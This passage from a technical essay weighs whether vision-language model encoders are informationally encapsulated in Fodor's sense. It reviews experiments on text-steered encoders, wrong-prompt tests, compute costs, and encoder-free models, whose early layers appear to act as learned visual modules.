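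Gopal and colleagues take this as a sign that language modulates visual perception inside InstructBLIP. But InstructBLIP's vision encoder receives no text, so any benefit from the hint must arise in the connector or the language model, where "foodstuff" could rule out most wrong guesses. Mooney images are also degraded, so the experiment would fail Fodor's third condition anyway. The result is more useful as a warning about similar experiments on people, because a system whose vision encoder receives no text can match or exceed human accuracy when given the same verbal hints. Better naming after a hint is therefore not enough to show that the hint changed early vision.

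### The cost of a wrong prompt

To check that SteerViT's success depended on the prompt, Ruthardt and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with prompts that named the wrong object. For example, SteerViT might have to match pictures containing a mop while the prompt described a rubber duck.

| Scene | DINOv2, no text | SteerViT, right object | SteerViT, wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 54.8% | 99.2% | 44.4% |
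| Kitchen | 38.0% | 98.6% | 43.6% |
| Living room | 30.8% | 96.6% | 49.4% |
| Park | 56.7% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| Suburb | 34.3% | 97.7% | 56.0% |
| Street | 47.6% | 90.8% | 34.4% |

On average, a wrong prompt lowered SteerViT's accuracy by 48.3 percentage points. It hardly changed the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP, which had text added after encoding. The drop confirms that the words alter what SteerViT encodes. The risk is that SteerViT's accuracy then depends heavily on the prompt being right.

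The damage was smaller when compared with having no text at all. With wrong prompts, SteerViT averaged about 47.7%, slightly above DINOv2, though it did clearly worse in the bathroom and street scenes. The gated steps add to the original patch vectors without replacing them, so much of what DINOv2 encodes probably survives a wrong prompt. SAM3, which finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, depends more on its prompt. It averaged about 93% with the right object and 28% with the wrong one, not far above chance.

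SteerViT also preserved most of DINOv2's general quality, keeping 98.8% of its average performance on seven tests of classification, segmentation and action recognition. Some individual scores changed more, with accuracy on car models falling from 83.8% to 77.7% and accuracy on dog breeds rising from 89.1% to 94.3%. All these tests used suitable prompts, such as "the car" for cars, so they don't show how well the encoder would classify cars if the user had asked about the trees behind them.

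Users can limit the influence of text by scaling the gates down after training. With the gates at 60% of their learned strength, the DINOv2 version had slightly better general quality than the original encoder and could still be steered well.

### Fodor's reasons for encapsulation

Fodor gave an evolutionary reason why beliefs and desires should not influence perception. An animal needs to know what is around it now, including what it does not expect and does not want to find. "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals," he wrote. He also expected perception to be fast and to accept false alarms, because fleeing from a shadow is less harmful than missing a predator. Slower, better-informed thought can then correct the mistakes. On this view, an organism benefits from having both kinds of system and keeping them separate.

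Speed is a weak reason to close an artificial encoder to outside information. With a 20-word prompt, SteerViT needs 133.8 billion operations per image, 36% more than DINOv2's 98.6 billion. In TabFlash, giving the encoder the question adds only 0.4% to the total computation. But the encoders in these experiments receive one short text that somebody has already chosen, and none of them has access to a language model's whole store of knowledge. Fodor was concerned with a perceptual system that could consult everything the organism knows, and finding the relevant beliefs would take it much longer.

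Protection from wishful seeing is a better reason, though the evidence is mixed. SteerViT's training may encourage wishful seeing, because every description referred to something in the picture and the predicted probabilities add up to one across the patches. The system therefore never had to learn to indicate that an object was absent. But when the researchers plotted its vectors for 500 photographs of eight kinds of object, the prompt "bird" separated birds more clearly from everything else. If the prompt had made the encoder find birds everywhere, the groups should have moved closer together.

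The wrong-prompt test comes closest to Fodor's worry, because the system has to register one object while the prompt directs it to another. On average, SteerViT did about as well as an encoder with no prompt, so a wrong prompt did not generally keep it from registering the rest of the scene, though the results for the street show that it sometimes can.

A closed encoder has another advantage when the prompt contains a false assumption. In the experiments with blue bananas, the visual tokens still carried evidence of blue even when the model answered "yellow", so better use of that evidence could have corrected the answer. If the assumption had altered the encoder's output, the language model might have had no independent evidence against it.

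### Encoding an image once

Engineers also have a reason unrelated to accuracy to keep the question out of the encoder. If the output depends only on the image, a system can compute it once and reuse it for every later question, whereas an encoder that also takes text must run again for each new prompt.

Encoding one photograph for ten questions takes 98.6 billion operations in total with DINOv2 and 1,338 billion with SteerViT. The difference is far greater for a search engine. DINOv2 would encode each photograph in an archive of a million once, however many searches follow, while SteerViT would have to encode all million again for each new description. SteerViT does this on a small scale in the retrieval test, where every candidate goes through the encoder with the prompt.

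Systems with a closed encoder can also save work in training by extracting each image's features once, in advance, and reusing them. In 2017, de Vries and colleagues had to run the whole image network and backpropagate through it for every question. This took so much memory that they used a 50-layer ResNet, while some competitors used features from a 152-layer one.

Inside the backbone, a system can also reuse the visual tokens for the next question about the same picture if the image comes before the text. Putting the text first prevents this reuse, just as an open encoder does.

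Connectors that use the question after encoding are a compromise, since the system can store the encoder's output and rerun only the connector for each new question. Balaji and colleagues' connector also cuts the number of visual tokens that the language model has to process from 729 to about 29. For a single image, the connector's added computation outweighed this saving, and the whole system ran at 0.87 times its normal speed. With eight images at a time, it ran at 1.53 times normal speed.

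Reuse may matter for people as well. A witness to an accident does not know which details the police will ask about a week later. If their visual system had recorded only what was relevant to their thoughts at the time, they could not answer most of the questions.

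## Training models with and without a separate encoder

### Encoders trained with and without captions

When an encoder learns from captions, language helps to set its weights. This influence occurs during training, so the encoder remains encapsulated while it processes an image.

People seem to be open to both kinds of influence. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that infants can hear some speech contrasts at six months but not at twelve, and that learning to read reorganises the visual cortex, including V1, its first stage. These changes come from learning. Another finding they cite looks more synchronic. Russian has two words for blue, and its speakers are faster at telling the two blues apart, but they lose this advantage if they do a verbal task at the same time. If learning the words had only retuned their colour vision, the verbal task should not matter. A CLIP encoder could show only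 the effects of learning.

CLIP-style encoders usually learn from billions of varied web images, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million more selected ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of captions by comparing released encoders. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on two billion captioned web images and used DINOv2's method on the same images without the captions, producing encoders with between 1 and 7 billion weights. They then froze each encoder, trained a projector and a language model to use its output, and evaluated the complete models on 16 question-answering tests.

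CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion weights. The image-only encoders kept improving and had a higher average than CLIP from 5 billion weights up. CLIP was still better at reading text and charts. Fan and colleagues suspected that an encoder could learn this from images alone if enough of them contained writing, so they trained more encoders on selected parts of the collection.

| Encoder with 2 billion weights | Training images | Average score | Text and charts |
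|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Image-only | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Image-only | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Image-only | The 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

An encoder trained without captions can thus learn to supply what a language model needs to read text in images. Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the selected images, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from captions. Language also played an indirect part in the image-only training, since a vision-language model selected the images that contained text.

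### Encoders that keep learning with the backbone

Language shapes an encoder more directly when developers keep training it after joining it to a language model, because training then adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in the model's answers. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, measured the benefit with a CLIP-style encoder and a backbone of 1.7 billion weights. On the same 16 tests, the model scored 47.5 when the encoder kept learning and 45.5 when it stayed frozen. The difference was larger for text and charts (40.3 against 36.6). They report that developers still use both methods: Muse Glimmer 30B has a frozen encoder, while the makers of Qwen3-VL updated theirs. Questions and answers influence an updated encoder far more during training, but it has no more access to the current question than a frozen one does.

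### What a separate encoder contributes

Some recent models have no pretrained encoder, and some have no encoder at all. Brown and colleagues point out that the usual design combines three choices. It uses pretrained weights, reserves some weights for images, and applies the image weights before combining the image with any text. Published models also differ in data and size, so comparing them can't show which choice matters. Brown and colleagues therefore trained their own models from scratch on the same data, varying one choice at a time.

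| Design | Separate pretraining | Weights reserved for images | Applied before the backbone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Qwen3-VL |
| Encoder trained from scratch with the backbone | No | Yes | Yes | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| Vision-only parts inside the backbone | No | Yes | No | Brown and colleagues' experimental models |
| Encoder-free | No | No, or very few | No | Google's Gemma 4 12B; Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab |

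The industry has not settled on either design. Brown and colleagues note that Inkling 2 Small, the successor to Inkling, has a vision encoder again, with 292 million weights.

To make the comparison fair, they gave each design the same lifetime compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations over all stages of training except the final instruction tuning:

*C*(lifetime) = Σ*ₛ* *C*(stage *s*)

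Suppose the compute budget is 1.04 × 10²² operations. A model with a pretrained encoder might use 1.54 × 10²¹ of them, about 15%, to pretrain the encoder, which leaves about 8.9 × 10²¹ for training the encoder and backbone together. A model without that stage can use the whole budget for joint training. Most earlier comparisons left out the compute used to pretrain the encoder, which can be very large. SigLIP 2, a popular encoder, processed 40 billion image-text examples in pretraining.

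At this budget, the encoder trained from scratch scored 49.0 on the visual tests, and encoders pretrained by four methods scored between 47.2 and 49.3. With a backbone of 4 billion weights and a smaller budget, the encoder trained from scratch beat all three pretrained encoders tested by at least 3.1 points. Pretraining didn't help even when Brown and colleagues didn't count it toward the budget. More pretraining raised an encoder's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model's score on the visual tests fell slightly, from 43.2 to 41.6. They pretrained these encoders on the same images they used for joint training, so a released encoder trained on other images might still help.

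The best of the four pretrained encoders had learned from images alone, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' findings. By contrast, the diachronic influence of language on the encoder trained from scratch was about as great as it could be. Its only training signal came from errors in predicting text, so language contributed to every adjustment to its weights.

Reserving weights for images made a much larger difference. When trained with 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, the model with an encoder scored 44.4 and the encoder-free model 39.0. The encoder has 0.4 billion weights, so Brown and colleagues added the same number to the encoder-free backbone, where words and images share them. The score stayed between 38.6 and 38.8, although the larger backbones did better on language tests. Across backbones from 1.7 to 6.4 billion weights, encoder-free models needed about three times as much compute to match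 models with an encoder. But when the enlarged backbones trained on as many tokens as the encoder model, which took more compute in total, the wider ones matched it once their added weights numbered about twice the encoder's.

The last choice is where to put the reserved weights. After attention, each layer of a transformer passes every token separately through a small feed-forward network. Brown and colleagues added a second one for visual tokens only. Leaving out a normalisation step, the calculation for token *i* is

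new *hᵢ* = *hᵢ* + *F*(*hᵢ*) + *mᵢ* Δ*F*(*hᵢ*)

where *F* is the shared network, Δ*F* is the vision-only one, and *mᵢ* is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for text. They tried several positions in a backbone of 28 layers, always with 0.4 billion added weights.

| Position of the added weights | Tokens that use them | Score on visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | Visual | 44.4 |
| First 8 layers | Visual | 45.0 |
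| All 28 layers | Visual | 39.4 |
| 8 layers spread through the backbone | Visual | 37.6 |
| Last 8 layers | Visual | 35.1 |
| First 8 layers | All | 42.3 |

The reserved weights worked as well in the first eight layers as in a separate encoder, but helped little or not at all when spread out or placed late. In the longest training runs, a version that also had vision-only attention weights performed about as well as the encoder, at 49.2 against 48.9 with the smaller backbone and 54.3 against 54.5 with the larger one.

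In these models the image always came before its text, so visual tokens inside the backbone had no more access to the prompt than they would have had in an encoder. The result therefore doesn't show that vision works just as well when language can reach it. Unlike in an encoder, the visual tokens passed through weights shared with words from the first layer on, but this is again a matter of training. A test of penetration would have to put the question before the image.

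### Visual information gain

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, encoder-free models fell furthest behind on questions about text and charts. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, found a way to measure what causes this kind of gap. They start from the loss, measured in nats, which is the average of −ln *p* over the text tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss doesn't always mean better vision, because a model can often guess the next word of a caption or document from the words before it.

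Ge and colleagues compute the loss on the same text three times. The model receives the real image, then the image with its squares of 32 by 32 pixels shuffled, then a plain grey image of the same size. The differences give the visual information gain and its two parts:

total = *L*(grey) − *L*(real)

global = *L*(grey) − *L*(shuffled)

layout = *L*(shuffled) − *L*(real)

Global information, such as colour and texture, survives when the squares of an image are shuffled. Layout information depends on how the squares fit together. Reading requires layout information because the letters of a word must be in order. The worked example below uses scanned documents and a small language model with 323 million weights. In one version, a single linear layer passes the pixels to the model, and in the other, a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder processes them first.

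| Documents, in nats per text token | Encoder-free | Frozen SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a grey image | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Loss with the shuffled image | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Loss with the real image | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Global information | 1.62 − 1.58 = 0.04 | 1.75 − 1.62 = 0.13 |
| Layout information | 1.58 − 1.52 = 0.06 | 1.62 − 0.92 = 0.70 |

A gain of 0.70 nats means that the correct order of the squares roughly doubles the typical probability of the correct token (e^0.70 is about 2). For the encoder-free model, the correct order raises that probability by only 6%.

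With shuffled images, the two versions' losses differed by at most 0.04 nats on five of the six kinds of image tested, so the encoder's advantage depended on the arrangement of the picture. Ge and colleagues also measured accuracy on the digits in answers about documents, which a model usually has to read off the page. Replacing the grey image with the real one raised this accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points without it. The encoder-free model's loss on documents fell by 0.83 nats during training, but the image never contributed more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement was in language.

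"Layout" here includes the shapes of objects as well as their positions. A dog's outline extends over many squares, so shuffling the squares destroys both, and the measure can't separate recognising the dog from locating it. Shuffled pictures are also unlike the images SigLIP 2 was trained on, so the measure could miss some of what the encoder extracts from single squares. Even so, the result fits Fodor's idea of an input system fairly well, because the encoder mostly adds information about how the parts of a scene go together, which a list of colours and textures would not supply.

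The encoder-free models that Ge and colleagues trained were small. On the same documents, large public models without an encoder (Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL) had between 0.53 and 0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder. LLaVA-1.5, which has an encoder but reduces every page to 336 by 336 pixels, had only 0.19. The encoder-free models acquired this information gradually. Mono-InternVL, for example, had 0.27 nats after its first stage of training and 0.72 at the end. Some gap may remain between models with and without an encoder, since a larger Gemma 4 model with an encoder had 0.20 nats more than the encoder-free one when both divided the page into about 260 tokens.

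### Disagreements about the encoder's advantage

In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) found no advantage in having a separate encoder. They trained 457 models from scratch, some with an encoder and some without. For both designs, loss fell with compute *C* at practically the same rate, in proportion to *C*^−0.049. The encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes and needed fewer weights for a given amount of compute.

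Brown and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the set-up. Shukor and colleagues had trained the encoder at a reduced learning rate, so each training step changed its weights much less than the backbone's. They had chosen the best of three reduced rates but, according to Brown and colleagues, had never tried the full rate. Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with a backbone of 1 billion weights.

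| Design | Encoder's learning rate | Score on visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | Same as the backbone's | 36.3 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | One tenth | 32.8 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | One hundredth, as in the earlier study | 31.2 |
| Encoder-free | No encoder | 31.0 |

The choice of measure also mattered. Shukor and colleagues averaged the loss over captions, documents that mix text with images, and plain text. Plain text involves no images, so including it makes any difference between the designs look smaller. In one of Brown and colleagues' comparisons, the two designs had the same averaged loss, but the model with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on visual questions. When Brown and colleagues combined the slow learning rate with ordinary web captions, they reproduced the earlier finding, and the encoder-free model had the lower loss on captions.

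Ge and colleagues explain the parity differently. They attribute an encoder's advantage to its pretrained weights, so it should disappear when both designs start from scratch. To test this, they gave SigLIP 2's architecture random weights and trained it with a language model. After 8 billion tokens, it had 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, compared with 0.018 for the encoder-free model and 0.47 for the frozen pretrained encoder. But 8 billion tokens is very little training. The shortest of Brown and colleagues' main runs used the equivalent of 56 billion, and by then their encoder trained from scratch was 5.3 points ahead of the encoder-free model. The two results are compatible if pretraining mainly gives an encoder a head start. Brown and colleagues' explanation is better supported because they changed the suspected settings and found that the advantage shrank.

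A head start can also be overtaken, and Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, tried to predict when. They compared encoder-free models with models built on a pretrained SigLIP 2, using 11 sizes of language model, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design could reach with compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *K* *C*^−*γ*

where *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, *K* sets the starting height of the rest and *γ* how fast it falls. At the largest budget in their fit, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute for the same loss on image data. Their loss was falling faster, however, and the curves should cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². For models trained on five times the usual amount of data, the crossing moves to about 1.2 × 10²². Both figures are tiny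 beside the roughly 10²⁵ operations that went into a recent flagship model, Kimi K2.5. Encoder-free models should catch up first on scientific figures and then on charts, but much later on screenshots, documents and captions. Ge and colleagues found the largest differences in layout information on those same three kinds of image.

Brown and colleagues' largest runs used more compute than Chen and colleagues predicted encoder-free models would need to catch up, but the encoder-free models were still behind. With 6.4 billion weights and 3.1 × 10²² operations, they scored 49.1 against 54.6, a gap about as large as in much shorter runs. With 4 billion weights, the gap narrowed from 6.8 points to 2.8 as training grew tenfold. The studies are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues predicted loss rather than test scores, mainly counted the language model's compute, and kept the encoder the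 same size while the language model grew. In Brown and colleagues' series with the 6.4-billion model, the encoder grew as well. It is easier to catch up with a model whose encoder stays the same size, so the forecast may reflect that choice as much as it reflects encoders in general.

### Early layers that do an encoder's work

When a model has no encoder, its language model has to turn pixels into useful representations itself. Chen and colleagues found that the early layers do much of this. They measured how much each visual token's vector changed after entering the language model. In models with an encoder, the vectors changed little in the early layers, because the encoder had already transformed them. Without an encoder, they changed much sooner. Text tokens behaved almost identically in both designs.

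This ability emerged rather suddenly. The encoder-free models' loss on image data fell slowly at first, then quickly. During the quick drop, the share of attention on visual tokens at layer 12 of one model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two changes reinforce each other. Training corrects errors only in the text, so visual tokens can improve only when text tokens attend to them, but attending to them helps little until they are informative. A pretrained encoder avoids this problem because it supplies informative visual tokens from the start.

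These findings show early visual processing, but not whether text affects it. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers, and Inkling-Small, which has 42. In Gemma's usual format the text comes before the image, so visual tokens can attend to the text from the first layer. The researchers gave each model 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with wrong ones, and measured how similar the visual tokens were across these conditions. In Gemma they stayed almost the same up to layer 12 and then diverged quickly. In Inkling-Small they stayed the same up to layer 10 and changed only slightly after that.

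A second experiment tested whether early mixing of text and image is useful. The researchers used 1,142 multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. They processed the question, the picture and the sound separately up to some layer, then joined them for the remaining layers. Keeping them apart for the first 12 layers had almost no effect on accuracy, which is normally 40.4% for Gemma and 43.8% for Inkling-Small. When the separation lasted longer, Gemma fell to 25%, which is chance, and Inkling-Small to about 37%. Inkling-Small's accuracy fell even though its visual tokens barely respond to text, apparently because it combines the different inputs mainly in the marker tokens between them.

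### A module that training produced

The first dozen layers of these models behave much like an encapsulated visual system, though nobody designed them to. Fodor expected modules to be largely innate, but a learned system can still be encapsulated. His requirement that the architecture itself limit access to information is a harder problem. A standard encoder's architecture does this, but Gemma's lets text in from the first layer, and only the learned weights keep the text from having much effect.

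If no text can change what Gemma's early layers compute about an image, those layers are closed to text in every way that matters while the model runs. One could object that the text is available to them and merely goes unused, but after training the weights are as fixed as the wiring, so the layers cannot start using it. This is harder to establish for Gemma than for a standard encoder, because reading the code is enough to rule out an effect from any prompt on a standard encoder, while the evidence on Gemma covers only the prompts that somebody has tried.

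The early layers satisfy some of Fodor's other marks less well than a separate encoder does. The same weights process words, pictures and sounds, so there is no dedicated circuitry in the obvious sense, though there may be some in a weaker sense. Harwath and colleagues trained small separate networks to imitate how Gemma's first 12 layers process sound, and networks with as little as 7% of those layers' weights kept most of the performance. A small part of the layers' capacity may therefore be enough for each kind of input, although they did not test this with images. In Chen and colleagues' models, each token passes through only 8 of 256 alternative subnetworks in a layer, and without an encoder the visual tokens were concentrated in fewer of them.

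The learned version comes closer than a separate encoder to Fodor's description of input systems as having shallow outputs. Harwath and colleagues compared the output of Gemma's layer 10 with that of two ordinary encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. Layer 10's output was about as good for classifying land use in satellite pictures, scoring 83.2% against 86.4% for SigLIP 2 and 81.7% for DINOv2. For identifying breeds of cat and dog, it scored only 53.7%, while both encoders exceeded 92%. Gemma may distinguish breeds in later layers, where what it has learned from text can help, or it may just be worse at breeds.

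The evidence for encapsulation also has weak points. For the wrong captions, Harwath and colleagues averaged the visual tokens over 60 different captions before comparing them, which would cancel out most of any single caption's effect. The right captions don't have this problem, but the similarity measure compares the overall pattern among many vectors and could miss a small change to a few of them. The relevance signal that Song and colleagues found in models with an encoder might be such a change. Training their relevance probes on Gemma's early layers would be a stricter test. If the probes stayed at chance in the first 12 layers and succeeded soon afterwards, that would be much better evidence that training had produced a boundary.
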